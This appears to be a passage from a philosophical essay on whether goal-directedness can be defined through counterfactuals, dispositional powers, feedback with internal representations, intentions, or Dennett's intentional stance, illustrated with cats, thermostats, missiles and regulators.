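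The definition says that the cat would have caught the mouse. This has at least one fault even when nothing unusual happens, because cats often miss, and a cat that would have missed this mouse was still hunting it. We could weaken the definition to say that the cat would have *pursued* the mouse. But to pursue something is to move with the goal of catching it, so the definition would use the notion it was meant to explain. The theorist needs a description of the cat's movements that covers an unsuccessful chase without mentioning the cat's goal.

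It is also unclear what the cat would have to do, since its goal could be to catch the mouse, to kill it or to eat it. Dispositions raise the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what a fragile thing is disposed to do, and mentions shattering, cracking, splintering and, for a house of cards, collapsing.

In the best-known counterexamples, the opportunity to reach the goal removes the goal. Tugby imagines that the cat's owner would offer it salmon, which it much prefers, the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then forget about the mouse, so the counterfactual is false. Yet the cat, which doesn't know its owner has any salmon, is waiting for a mouse.

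Scheffler has a similar example of a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. The natural counterfactual is that the dog would leave if the door opened. But suppose, as Tugby does in developing an objection of Nissen's, that it is freezing outside. The dog would feel the cold and stay inside. If the counterfactual determined the dog's goal, we would have to say that the dog wasn't trying to get out.

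In 1981 Nissen used two human examples against Nagel. One person has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. Another has the goal of lifting a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as he tried.

Philosophers later had the same argument about dispositions, and the parallel between the two debates is the main point of Tugby's article. In 1994 C. B. Martin considered the claim that a wire is live if and only if current would flow into any conductor that touched it. He imagined a device called an "electro-fink" that cuts off the power at the instant of contact. No current would flow, but the wire is live until something touches it. The salmon and the cold air play the same role in the cat and dog examples as the electro-fink does here.

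### Holding the cat fixed

An electro-fink works by changing the wire. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis therefore revised the analysis to consider what would happen if the object kept the internal property responsible for its disposition. Roughly, something is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it has an internal property *B* such that, if it received the stimulus and kept *B* for long enough, the two together would cause the response. A wire connected to the mains has such a property, because current would flow if a conductor touched the wire while it stayed connected.

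The same revision applies to goals. We ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had come out and the cat had kept certain physical and psychological properties until the hunt was over. A cat that kept its interest in the mouse would ignore the salmon, and a weightlifter whose muscles stayed sound would lift the weight, so the revised test gives the right answer in both cases.

If the property we hold fixed is the cat's desire for a mouse, the definition relies on a mental state directed at a goal. A reductive theorist would have to describe the relevant state of the cat's brain without mentioning what it is a desire for. Lewis does not name the property; he requires only that *some* internal property would lead to the response. This test is too weak for goals. The cat also likes cream, and if a bowl of cream appeared and the cat still liked cream, it would drink it. By this test, the crouching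 cat already has the goal of getting cream.

Keeping a system's internal properties fixed doesn't help when those properties cause the failure. The light-chasing machine in the 1943 paper, which overshoots its target, would keep overshooting as long as its feedback stayed the same.

The revision also fails to account for outside interference. The philosopher Alexander Bird gives the example of a pile of uranium above its critical mass, which is disposed to undergo a chain reaction. Boron rods absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction, apparently without changing the uranium's internal properties. So the uranium has the disposition, but Lewis's counterfactual is false of it. Philosophers call this kind of interference an "antidote" or a "mask".

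The pulleys in Hershberger's experiment are a real example of an antidote, because they kept most of the chicks from their food without changing the chicks. The chicks would usually fail a definition that required them to reach the cup with their internal properties held fixed.

Some objects would also give the response without having the disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes a noise when struck. A man nearby hates the noise and would tear the dish apart if he heard it. So the dish would break if struck, because the man's reaction mimics fragility.

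Tugby reads Ehring's bird in both ways. The bird may mimic the goal of wounding, because it always behaves as though it had that goal. Or it may have the goal of killing while something outside it masks that goal, such as confusing shadows cast by its prey. The second reading is easier to defend, because if the bird would kill in ordinary light, we have a reason to say that killing is its goal and that the shadows interfere. On the first reading, every actual and possible attack ends in a wound, so it is harder to say what makes the bird's goal anything other than wounding.

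Scheffler's cat can also look like a case of mimicry. Scheffler observed that the cat would go after a bowl of cream within its reach just as surely as it would go after a mouse. Both counterfactuals are true, but only the one about the mouse describes what the cat is crouching there for.

### What counts as an obstacle?

Woodfield didn't share the view of theorists like Braithwaite, but he considered a more general repair on their behalf. Under this repair, behaviour has an outcome as its goal if it would have ended in that outcome had there been no obstacles and nothing essential missing. This seems to cover all the cases, including the salmon, the cold, the pulled muscle and the shadows.

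The definition needs an account of what counts as an obstacle. Obstacles cannot all be listed, because there is no limit to the things that might go wrong with a hunt. If an obstacle is anything that would prevent the outcome, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. Tugby objects that this is trivially true. It would also be true of any outcome, since the cat would climb Mount Everest unless something stopped it. If an obstacle is instead anything that interferes with the system's *goal*, the definition is circular.

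One could appeal instead to normal or ideal conditions, but Tugby suspects that this only hides the circle.

The goal we ascribe to the heated room depends on what we count as an obstacle. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 18 degrees. If the leaking walls are an obstacle, the goal is 20 degrees, which the room would reach without the leak. If the heater is an obstacle, the goal is 0 degrees, because the room would cool to that temperature without the heater. If neither is an obstacle, the goal is the 18 degrees that the room actually reaches. The equation for the room's temperature doesn't distinguish the system from the obstacle.

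Two proposals avoid defining obstacles by goals. The first is statistical. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that something has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the cases in which it received the stimulus. If the cat would catch the mouse in, say, three cases out of ten, the unlucky hunts and the occasional salmon no longer matter. But someone has to decide what proportion is suitable, and Tugby reports a further worry that the proposal is trivial. It also doesn't help with Ehring's bird, which would wound its prey far more often than it would kill it.

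The other solution uses the control link, which the heater has and the leaking wall doesn't. We could define an obstacle as whatever the regulating part works against. The leak is then an obstacle, and without it the room would reach 20. This definition depends on the heater's wiring, not on anyone's idea of what the room is for. It works less well when the fault lies in the regulating part itself, as in the overshooting machine, because removing every outside influence leaves the fault in place.

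Philosophers are still looking for a satisfactory analysis of dispositions. Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, assesses strategies for defending Lewis against masks and mimics. *Lewis’ Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) proposes a reformulation meant to avoid both masking and finks. If one of these proposals succeeds, it might provide a model for goals. Tugby claims only that the record of counterfactual definitions is discouraging enough to make other approaches worth trying, not that no such definition could work.

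### What is the cat responding to?

All these definitions ask where the behaviour would have *ended*. A reductive theorist could ask instead what the present behaviour depends on.

Suppose the smell of mice and a faint scratching come from the hole. If we moved both to a second hole, the cat would go and crouch there. If we removed them, it would soon wander off. Cream in the next room makes no difference to the crouching, and when the cat notices cream, it stops crouching and does something else. So although the cat would pursue either a mouse or cream, its crouching is sensitive only to signs of mice. We can find this out even if no mouse ever comes out of the hole.

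This seems to answer Scheffler's example fairly well. It also helps with the salmon case, because the crouching depends on signs of mice until the owner appears. The theorist no longer has to predict how the hunt would end, and so doesn't have to imagine it without everything that might spoil it.

But the cat would also crouch outside a hole that contained a loudspeaker playing the sound of scratching. Its behaviour depends on the sound and the smell, and a mouse is only their usual source. Anyone who says the goal is a mouse must explain why it isn't the sound. The plankton that followed an experimenter's lamp raised the same question. Constant light was a plausible goal for them, but being near a scratching sound is a much less plausible goal for a cat. That the cat crouches in response to signs of mice also doesn't settle whether it means to eat the mouse or only to play with it.

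### Goals as irreducible powers

Tugby draws a different lesson from the failure of the counterfactual definitions. Martin, George Molnar and other philosophers responded to the difficulties by accepting dispositions as real properties, or powers, that nobody can define in other terms. On this view, being live isn't the same as satisfying a counterfactual about conductors. The wire's power explains why current would normally flow, and the wire still has that power when an electro-fink is about to cut off the current.

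Tugby proposes treating goals the same way. A goal-directed system has a power to bring about some outcome, and that outcome is its goal. The power is plastic and persistent, meaning that the system can exercise it from different starting positions and despite various obstacles. The falcon has a power to catch pigeons, and it has this power when it is asleep, when it is chasing a pigeon and when the pigeon gets away.

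On this view, a system can have a goal it never reaches, just as a lump of salt that never gets wet is still soluble. Similarly, a missile in its holding bay already has a goal in what Tugby calls the latent sense, and the goal becomes active when the missile takes off.

Tugby draws on the philosopher Nick Kroll to explain how a power can be directed at something that doesn't happen. Kroll holds that to have a disposition is to be in a state directed at an end. When something activates the disposition, either the end comes about at once or a process begins that would lead to it if not interrupted. The "if not interrupted" condition sounds like Woodfield's clause about obstacles, but Kroll doesn't use it to define the end. In his view, the conditional follows from the state already being directed at the end.

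Critics object that a basic state of directedness is no easier to understand than a disposition. David Armstrong asked how an object can point to something that doesn't exist. Molnar answered that powers are directed at their effects much as thoughts are directed at what they are about, so that even an electron has a kind of physical intentionality. Tugby rejects this, partly because a thought can be about a thing without doing anything to produce it.

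Tugby's own answer depends on the difference between a type and its instances. A particular lump of salt may never dissolve, but dissolving is a type of event, and solubility is directed at the type. Even if nothing soluble ever dissolved anywhere, the type would still exist, because Tugby follows Plato in holding that types don't need instances. Followers of Aristotle, who think that a type needs at least one instance, would have to say that nothing in such a world is soluble. So Tugby's full account of why a missile has a goal even when it misses makes a large assumption, that there are abstract objects outside space and time.

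Tugby also argues that the reductive theorist must explain what makes the counterfactuals about the dog true, which the powers theory can do. If the dog would leave the cave because it has the goal of leaving, then the goal explains the counterfactual and can't consist in it. This is a serious challenge in the dog's case, since the obvious explanation of why it would leave is that it wants to. But we can explain why the heated room would warm up again after someone cooled it by describing the sensor, the wire and the boiler, without mentioning a goal. The mechanism could then make true both the counterfactuals and the statement that the heater has a goal. Tugby could reply that sensors and boilers themselves work through powers. But these are powers to conduct electricity or burn gas, and a reductive theorist can accept them without adding a further power to keep the room at 20 degrees.

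The powers theory has more trouble with the second problem, of too many goals. Ehring's bird may have the power to kill, as Tugby says, if it has the right anatomy and psychology. It also has the power to wound, which it exercises far more often. The cat has the power to catch mice and to drink cream. All these powers are directed at something, so directedness alone doesn't determine which of them gives the system its goal.

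Tugby has part of an answer. He says that a doctor has, in some sense, a power to heal and a power to murder, but that a benevolent doctor has only the first immediately, because she would have to change a great deal before she could exercise the second. This distinction fits the doctor, but the cat could drink cream without changing at all. A better reply would be that the cat's power to catch mice is active and its power to drink cream is latent. We then need to know what makes a power active, and the natural answer is that something about the smell and the scratching has triggered it. That is a causal fact about what the crouching depends on, and a reductive theorist can use it too.

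Tugby openly gives up the reductive aim. He thinks that higher-level powers may depend on lower-level ones without being reducible to them, so a missile's power to chase aircraft could depend on its circuits and still be something extra. But he keeps Nagel's other aim of treating the goal as the missile's own, whatever its designer intended, without requiring a mind or an evolutionary history. Someone who only wants to know whether goals can exist without intentions could therefore accept either theory. But Nagel's readers expected to learn what having a goal consists in, and Tugby's answer is partly that it consists in being directed at an end.

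### Goals that nothing could reach

Smith's spaceship is a harder case than the cat, because no change in Smith's circumstances would let him succeed. Ehring followed up his 1984 criticism of Nagel with a short article on this subject, *Teleology and impossible goals* (1986).

Smith can persist by burning more fuel when the ship loses speed, replacing a broken engine and continuing to accelerate for years. A ship at 99% of the speed of light has nearly five times as much kinetic energy as it had at 90%, and at 99.9% it has more than sixteen times as much. No finite amount of energy would take it to 100%. So everything Smith does fits the goal of getting close to the speed of light at least as well as the goal of exceeding it.

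A counterfactual theorist could say that Smith would go faster than light if the laws of nature allowed it. But if we treat the laws of nature as obstacles, almost any outcome is within reach. A marble would fly out of its bowl if gravity pushed upwards, but that doesn't make flying its goal.

The powers theory has an equally serious problem, as Tugby acknowledges. If Smith's goal is what he has a power to bring about, and he has no power to exceed the speed of light, then he doesn't have that goal. Barbara Vetter ties powers closely to possibility, and denies that anything has the power to do the impossible. Others, including C. S. Jenkins and Daniel Nolan, accept such powers. For instance, a car might have the power to move in a certain way on a frictionless surface, even if our world could never contain such a surface.

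Tugby thinks that his Platonism allows powers of this second kind. If travelling faster than light exists as a type, even though nothing in our world could be an instance of it, then Smith's behaviour could be directed at that type. But the existence of the type doesn't show that Smith is connected to it. We normally find out what powers a thing has by putting it in suitable conditions and seeing what it does. No conditions are suitable for testing this power, so it is unclear what would be evidence for or against Smith having it.

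Some goals would be impossible to reach under any laws of nature. A mathematician, for example, may spend years trying to prove a conjecture that is in fact false. Tugby doubts that there are properties that are logically impossible to instantiate, so he considers saying that a goal like hers comes from an intention and needs no corresponding power. The missile's goal would still come from powers, and Tugby counts this lack of unity as a disadvantage.

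Appealing to intentions doesn't remove the difficulty, because something must also make an intention count as an attempt at one thing and not another. Ludwig (1995), in *Trying the Impossible*, argues that people can intend to do what they believe to be impossible. His opponent, Fred Adams, argued that nothing would then explain what a particular attempt is an attempt to do. In that case, Ludwig could apparently try to fly across the Atlantic merely by typing the summary of his article, which is absurd. Smith and the mathematician both believe that they might succeed, so Adams could allow that they are trying. Their beliefs connect the burning of the fuel and the pages of algebra to results that these can't produce.

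But it isn't obvious that only thinkers can have impossible goals. Suppose someone builds two freezers and mistakenly sets one to −290°C and the other to −300°C. The lowest possible temperature is about −273°C, so both freezers run constantly and would do so at any possible temperature. Neither can reach its setting, and the temperatures they produce don't distinguish them. But if an engineer sent each freezer a false sensor reading of −295°C, the one set to −290°C would switch off and the one set to −300°C would keep running.

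## Does having a goal require a representation or an intention?

The two freezers with impossibly cold settings behave alike, so only something inside them can distinguish their goals. Perhaps a system's goal is the outcome that one of its internal states represents. The philosopher Fred Adams added this idea to the feedback account, which could then allow for goals a system never reaches.

### Adams's model

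Adams introduced the model in *A Goal-State Theory of Function Attributions* (1979). A goal-directed system, on this view, has three features:

1. It contains an internal representation of the goal state.
2. Information about its own state and output returns to it as input.
3. What it does next depends on that information, in such a way that its successive operations reduce the difference between its present state and the goal state.

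As Tugby describes the model, the system gets its signals from a representation of the target, not the target itself. A cat at an empty hole therefore needs an internal state that stands for catching a mouse, rather than a signal from one, and its behaviour must depend on the difference between that state and its present situation.

The model can also be used to separate a goal from its side effects. Adams and Mele (1987), in *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action*, discuss the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a sniper who fires at the enemy, knowing that the shot will alert them to his presence. Harman thinks the sniper alerts them intentionally, though he doesn't intend to. Whether or not Harman is right, the sniper's corrections show what his goal is. He fires again if he misses, but he does nothing to alert the enemy if they don't notice the shot.

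But adding a representation solves the problem of failure only if something determines what the internal state represents. Suppose a heat-seeking missile flies into a flare released by the aircraft it was fired at. The missile has missed if the state represents an aircraft, but it has hit its target if the state represents a hot object.

### Ehring's objections and Adams's reply

Ehring criticised feedback accounts in *Negative Feedback and Goals* (1984), and Adams answered in *Feedback About Feedback* (1986).

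In Ehring's lottery example, the ticket buyer gets no information about the draw in time to improve her chances, so she seems to have a goal without feedback about it.

Adams's reply distinguished different forms of feedback, and Adams and Mele warn that people who overlook the distinction misunderstand what feedback models can explain. In a closed loop, the senses register the result of a movement and the system corrects the movement. Adams and Mele contrast this with "positive (open loop)" feedback, which seems to work by sending a copy of the outgoing command back into the system. This is different from the positive feedback that makes a microphone howl. A frog's brain could use the copy to register that it had sent the command to strike before the frog saw the result.

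This might help with fast movements, but it doesn't obviously help with the lottery, because a copy of the command to buy a ticket contains no information about the draw. A defender of Adams could point out that buying a ticket involves plenty of ordinary feedback, as when the buyer finds the first shop shut and walks to another. But this feedback steers her only towards having a ticket. Only her thought of the jackpot makes the ticket a step towards winning, so the representation determines her goal without any feedback about that goal.

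According to Tugby, Ehring also argued that appealing to representation leads to circularity. The heated room shows how this could happen. The heater has several internal states, including the position of its dial and the bend of its bimetallic strip. If we say the dial's position represents the goal because it stands for the temperature the heater is trying to reach, we have used the notion of a goal to pick out the representation.

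Adams therefore needs to identify the representation of the goal by its causal role, because looking for whatever alters the outcome isn't enough. When it is 0 degrees outside, turning the dial from 20 to 22 has the same effect on the room's resting temperature as making the heater eleven times as strong.

On a day when it is 20 degrees outside, the stronger heater leaves the room at 20, while turning the dial to 22 warms the room to 21.8. However strong the heater is, it can't warm the room past 20 unless someone turns the dial. So the dial, unlike the heater's strength, determines the temperature at which the heater's output falls to zero. An engineer can discover this without deciding what the heater's goal is, so this circle is avoidable.

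A second circularity is harder to avoid. Adams and Mele favour Fred Dretske's theory of how internal states get their content. The theory starts from information, in the sense that smoke carries the information that there is a fire. Adams and Mele note that a signal can't carry false information in this sense. A dial set to 20 in a room at 18 degrees doesn't carry the information that the room is at 20, so representing a goal must involve more than carrying information.

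In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and a state can have a function that it fails to perform. But Adams's 1979 theory explained functions in terms of goals. If goals depend on representations, representations on functions, and functions on goals, the explanation is circular.

Dretske's answer is that learning can give a state its function. If a state of an animal's brain reliably indicates food, and through learning comes to control the animal's movements for that reason, it acquires the function of indicating food. This explanation is causal, but it makes a goal depend on the system's past. It also doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat, which doesn't learn. He thought that the states of such instruments get their functions from the people who make and use them.

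### Does the dial represent 20 degrees?

Adams suggests that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature. Tugby points out that the representation has to be intrinsic to the system, so it can't depend on our reading the dial. A thermostat would work just as well without the numbers on its dial.

Suppose the factory prints the numbers on the heater's dial two degrees too low, so that "18" marks the position at which the heater's output falls to zero at 20 degrees. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 18, and the owner thinks the dial is accurate. The misprint changes nothing inside the heater, so it would make the goal 18 only if the printed number, rather than the mechanism, determined the goal.

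We can also describe the mechanism without mentioning representation. The dial sets how far the bimetallic strip must bend before the heating turns off. We can predict everything the thermostat does from this description and the facts about the room and the weather. This doesn't show that the dial represents nothing, because a complete description of the nerve cells in a cat's brain might also let us predict the cat's movements without using the word "represent". But we still need a positive reason to say that the dial represents something.

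In *Emotion Regulation and Goal-Directedness*, Wajnerman Paz (2018) takes up the philosopher Justin Garson's comparison of two thermostats. The symbolic one converts its sensor readings into symbols and stores them in a small computer's memory. Its program includes an instruction to turn on the burner if the stored number is below 20. In the non-symbolic one, a bimetallic strip bends as the air cools and opens a valve that sends more fuel to the burner.

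Unlike a computer, the thermostat's strip has no division between data and a program that operates on them. Its bend may carry information about the temperature, but the strip moves the valve directly, so no further process uses that information. Wajnerman Paz concludes that there is no reason to describe this thermostat in terms of representations, although it is plastic and persistent and uses negative feedback.

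The symbolic thermostat supports Adams less than one might expect, because its memory holds the *present* temperature, while the 20 is part of an instruction. A programmer could store the 20 in memory as well, but the thermostat would behave exactly as before, and it would be strange if this change gave it a goal.

A better test might be whether a system can use its setting in more than one way. A thermostat might use a stored value of 20 to control the boiler, calculate how long the room will take to warm up, and determine whether to close the blinds. An error in the stored value would affect all three in ways that make sense if the value stands for a temperature. The setting on an ordinary dial has only one use, so there is much less reason to say it stands for anything.

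Tugby's more general objection is that we may be using a mentalistic metaphor when we say that a thermostat represents a temperature, since a thermostat has nothing like a mind. Representations can be about things that don't exist, and Adams relies on this to deal with missing targets. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", which is different from having an intention, and many follow Franz Brentano in regarding it as the mark of the mental.

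The freezers support this suspicion. We could describe one of them as having a setting about an impossible temperature, or we could say that it would switch off below a threshold that no correct sensor reading will ever reach. The second description uses only an ordinary causal fact, and it is enough to distinguish this freezer from the other. So Adams may be right that an internal state determines the goal of a system that always fails, even if that state doesn't represent anything.

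### Regulation without a stored set point

Some systems have no dial for setting a target. Wajnerman Paz describes how fat tissue releases the hormone leptin in proportion to the body's fat stores. Leptin inhibits nerve cells that stimulate eating, so the animal eats less and uses more energy. If its fat stores shrink, leptin levels fall, and the animal eats more and uses less energy.

As a made-up example, suppose that an animal with *F* units of fat eats 100 − 0.1*F* units of energy a day and uses 60 + 0.1*F*. At 200 units of fat, it eats and uses 80, so its weight is steady. At 100 units it eats 90 and uses 70, and at 300 it eats 70 and uses 90, so in both cases its fat returns to 200 units.

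Eating and energy use happen to balance when the animal's fat stores are at 200, but that number isn't recorded anywhere in the animal. If richer food added 20 units to what the animal ate each day, its fat stores would settle at 300, and nothing in the animal would indicate that this was too much.

A bath with the tap running also settles at a depth that nothing stores. But the hormone leptin provides a control link that the bath lacks. Mice with a defective leptin gene eat far too much and grow very fat, and injections of leptin reduce their appetite. Leptin's effect on eating can therefore fail while the fat tissue and the animal's ability to eat remain. A structural theorist can argue from this that the animal's body has the goal of keeping its fat stores steady.

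Wajnerman Paz uses such examples to argue against a requirement that seems natural in psychology. James Gross, who studies how people regulate their emotions, holds that this regulation requires a goal, and his model involves comparing a representation of the world with one of a desired state. The goal requirement is meant to exclude accidents. If a passer-by happens to step on a spider that is frightening a woman, her fear stops, but nobody has regulated it. Wajnerman Paz replies that plasticity and persistence already exclude accidents, because a regulated process would have produced the same result in many other circumstances.

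This reply is good, but its examples don't all support it equally well. Wajnerman Paz also cites habituation, in which an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus. In some species this happens because sensory neurons become less effective at triggering the neurons that produce the response. It's unclear what value this process corrects towards, or what deviation it reduces. Leptin provides a clearer example of a feedback loop with no stored set point.

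*Grounds for Cognition* (2015) gives a different reason to think that goals don't depend on representations. On this account, organisms pursue goals because their genes programme them to maintain and replicate themselves. They need guidance because they have goals, and this need explains how cognition is designed and how it works. If so, animals represent the world because they have goals, not the other way round. Adams could accept this for an organism's general goal of survival and still say that a cat has the goal of catching a mouse only if it represents one.

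### What must a good regulator contain?

Two results from cybernetics and control theory seem to show that regulators need internal models. The better known comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 article, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

Conant and Ashby consider a system, a regulator that takes an action for each state of the system, and an outcome that depends on both the state and the action. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes vary more. They prove that the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

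The heater with an outdoor thermometer shows how the proof works. Suppose the outside temperature is 10, 0 or −10 degrees, and the heater supplies 1, 2 or 3 degrees an hour respectively, so the room is always at 20. If the heater sometimes supplied 3 when the outside temperature was 0, the room would sometimes be at 30. The entropy of the room's temperature would be higher, and we could reduce it by making the heater respond consistently to that weather. In general, if a regulator's responses to one state lead to several outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of them is already the most common. If two actions lead to the same outcome, a simpler regulator uses only one of them.

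The "model" is just this rule from states of the system to actions of the regulator, and it can be trivial. In a room so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, a heater with a constant output would be the best regulator. It would count as a model of the weather because giving the same output in all weather is still such a rule.

The theorem is even less useful for finding a goal. A heater that supplied 4, 5 and 6 degrees an hour would keep the room at 50 degrees in all three kinds of weather, which also gives an entropy of zero. So the theorem doesn't distinguish a comfortable room from an unbearable one. It concerns a model of the system being regulated, whereas Adams requires a representation of the outcome.

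The theorem also does not show that a feedback heater contains a model. It assumes that the regulator's action can depend on the exact state of the system, but a feedback heater responds only to the error. Conant and Ashby regarded control by error as inferior because some error has to occur before the regulator can correct it.

The internal model principle does apply to feedback. Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved it for linear systems in the mid-1970s. They showed that if a controller eliminates the error in the long run for a class of outside disturbances, and still does so after small changes in the system it controls, it must use feedback and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

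For steady weather, the copy is very simple, and an integral controller contains it. We can turn the feedback heater into one by adding a second term, *v*, to its output:

d*v*/d*t* = 0.2(20 − *T*)

When it is 0 degrees outside, *v* settles at 2 and the room settles at exactly 20. When it is −10 outside, *v* settles at 3. If it is 0 outside and someone opens a window, doubling the heat loss, *v* rises to 4 and the room returns to 20.

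Steady weather stays the same unless something changes it, and *v* stays the same when the error is zero. In this sense the heater contains a model of the weather, but the model works only for steady weather. If the outside temperature kept falling by one degree an hour, *v* would have to keep rising by 0.1 an hour, which requires a constant error of half a degree. Eliminating that error would require another stage of accumulation, and perfectly compensating for a daily temperature cycle would require a part that could produce a 24-hour rhythm.

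This constrains the internal structure of controllers, but it is a weak kind of modelling. A bucket also keeps its contents when nobody adds or removes water, and we wouldn't say it represents steady weather. The value of *v* carries information about the heat loss, since it is 2 on the milder day and 3 on the colder one. But neither its value nor the way it changes represents the goal of 20 degrees, which enters through the error, and the principle doesn't require the controller to store that goal.

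The bacterium *E. coli* shows how a controller can work without a stored 20. When it meets more of a chemical that attracts it, the activity of its receptors changes and then returns to its previous level, even if the chemical is still there. Yi, Huang and colleagues argued in 2000 that this is integral control, the same method as in the improved heater. In a simplified version, one enzyme adds chemical tags to the receptors at a constant rate of 3 a second, and another removes them at a rate equal to the receptors' activity, so the number of tags can stop changing only when the activity is 3.

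The ratio between two reaction rates determines the level at which the activity settles. No part of the bacterium compares the activity with a stored value of 3. So if integral controllers must keep track of their set points internally, as Weinberger concludes, keeping track can't always require a separate record.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues prove a newer, broader version of the theorem. Whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its senses. But Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer imposes this model, and that the model may be trivial. Good regulation alone therefore doesn't establish that a system's goals are objective properties of it.

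### Are goals wants or intentions?

If a thermostat's dial represents nothing without a person to read it, perhaps only creatures with minds literally have goals. Woodfield developed a view of this kind in *Teleology* (1976). Roughly, someone who acts for the sake of a goal wants it and believes that the action will contribute to it. She can have this desire and belief even if she fails, so the view deals well with the man who wants to fly faster than light and, if cats have beliefs, with the cat.

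Woodfield also wanted to unify goals and functions. He held that in both cases something happens because it contributes to a good end. In purposeful action the agent believes the end is good, while in biology the end is in fact good for the organism. Shivering, for instance, produces heat, which benefits the animal.

Nissen (1984), in *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, argues that this removes the unity Woodfield was looking for, because being good is different from appearing good. Poisoned water appears good to a thirsty traveller, while the warmth from shivering is good for an animal that does not judge it to be good. Nissen adds that "good" means "desired" in the first kind of case and "beneficial" in the second.

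Nissen also denies that people desire all of their goals. A man who visits a dull relative out of duty seems to have the goal of getting there, though he would much rather stay at home. Woodfield could reply that the man wants to do his duty. But if having a goal is enough to show that someone wants it, then "wanting" something just means having it as a goal, and the analysis no longer explains much.

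Nissen held that attempts to remove the mind from teleology fail and that having a goal depends on an intention. Intention fits the case of the dutiful visitor better than desire does, because he surely intends to visit. Intention also distinguishes a goal from a foreseen side effect, since the sniper intends to shoot the enemy but not to alert them.

If having a goal requires an intention, most of the systems in the debate don't literally have goals. It is doubtful whether a frog intends to catch a fly, and a missile and a kidney certainly intend nothing. Someone who accepts this view has to treat most biological talk of goals as metaphor or attribute the goals to a designer. This consequence doesn't refute the view, since ordinary language might be full of metaphors, but the view leaves out something that biologists seem to have discovered about kidneys. Kidneys do compensate for heavy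 drinking and for sweating, and this needs a description whether or not we use the word "goal".

A theory of this kind is also reductive only if we can explain intentions without mentioning goals, which Tugby doubts.

Adams takes the opposite approach and explains intentions by feedback. Adams and Mele argue that an intention guides and sustains the movements of an action, while perception supplies information about their progress. Someone who intends to pick up a glass keeps adjusting her hand until she is holding the glass. They criticise the philosopher John Searle because his theory of action includes nothing that functions as negative feedback. They hope eventually to have a single model of all goal-directed behaviour, with modifications for different types of system. On this approach, an intention is a sophisticated kind of goal representation, so a creature could have goals without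 intentions.

### Can a machine borrow its purpose?

Machines seem to be the easiest case for someone who ties goals to minds, because people design them. *Functions From Regulation* illustrates this view with a stapler, whose maker's intentions led to its production and gave it its function. A missile's goal might come from its makers in the same way. This would explain why the missile has the goal of destroying an aircraft even when it chases a flare, and would determine what the thermostat's dial represents.

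But a stapler only has a function, and doesn't pursue anything that could conflict with its maker's intentions. That conflict can arise in a machine that steers itself, such as Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon that hunts down the wrong people.

Suppose the designer meant the weapon to recognise enemy soldiers, but a mistake makes it respond to medics' bright jackets. It flies past soldiers and follows medics, turning when they turn and searching again when it loses sight of them. If a soldier put on a medic's jacket, the weapon would start to chase him. It would behave the same way if the designer had intended it to kill medics.

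The designer's intention still matters because it gives us a reason to call the weapon defective. We can say that its *purpose* is to attack soldiers and its *goal* is to reach people in bright jackets. Someone who insists that its real goal is to attack soldiers will need another word for what it does when it follows the medics. Tugby mentions a parallel argument by John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter that some things regularly perform functions nobody designed them for.

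The weapon example shows that if a self-steering machine has a goal of its own, the designer's intention doesn't determine it. It doesn't prove that every machine has such a goal. The example also depends on how systematic the mistake is. If the weapon confused a medic with a soldier once in a thousand flights, it would be more natural to say that it was targeting soldiers and had made an error.

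Daniel Dennett questions whether a goal is any less real because it derives from someone else's. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagines someone who wants to survive in suspended animation for several centuries and builds a robot to house and protect his body. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and make plans that its designer couldn't foresee. Its goals may be derived from his, but our own goals have a similar origin if our bodies are survival machines for our genes, as biologists sometimes describe them. Dennett concludes that if derived goals aren't real, ours aren't either.

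The comparison is persuasive about where goals come from, although natural selection has no intentions from which ours could derive. An opponent could accept that humans have a history like the robot's and still say that they differ from it because they are conscious. That would be an argument about minds and would no longer depend on who built the system.

### Goals and successful prediction

Dennett's positive view starts from three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use its physical make-up, use what its parts are designed to do, or take what he calls the "intentional stance". In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever it believes will get it what it wants. If this reliably works, we are justified in ascribing the beliefs and wants, and for Dennett nothing more is needed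 for them to be genuine.

The strategy of ascribing goals works even when the goal is not reached, because it is used to predict the next move rather than the final result. Someone who ascribes to a falcon the goal of catching a pigeon will expect the falcon to turn when the pigeon turns, and will be right even if the pigeon escapes.

Dennett argues that ascribing a desire to a lectern gives us no predictions we couldn't make without it. If we say that the lectern wants to stay where it is, we correctly predict that it won't move, but we could have predicted that anyway. Similarly, we can predict where a marble in a bowl will stop from the shape of the bowl, without adding that the marble wants to be at the bottom. By contrast, a chess computer's opponent can often predict a good move by assuming that the computer wants to win, without knowing anything about its circuits.

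Dennett puts a thermostat near the lower end of this range. We can predict what it will do by saying that it wants the room at a certain temperature and believes that the room is too cold. But its connection with temperature is slight, because its control unit could regulate the level of liquid in a tank in the same way. If we gave it more sensors and more ways of controlling the room, fewer other uses would fit, and we would have more reason to say that its states concerned this room and its temperature. This is similar to the test of using one setting in several ways, and it makes the difference between a switch and a representation a matter of degree.

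An obvious objection is that usefulness depends on who is predicting. Beings with unlimited knowledge of physics could calculate every movement of a falcon from its particles, and they would gain nothing by ascribing a goal to it. Yet it would be absurd to say that the falcon had no goal because such beings existed. Dennett replies that they would be missing something real. Many different arrangements of particles would lead the falcon to the same pigeon, and someone who knew only the physics wouldn't see what those arrangements had in common.

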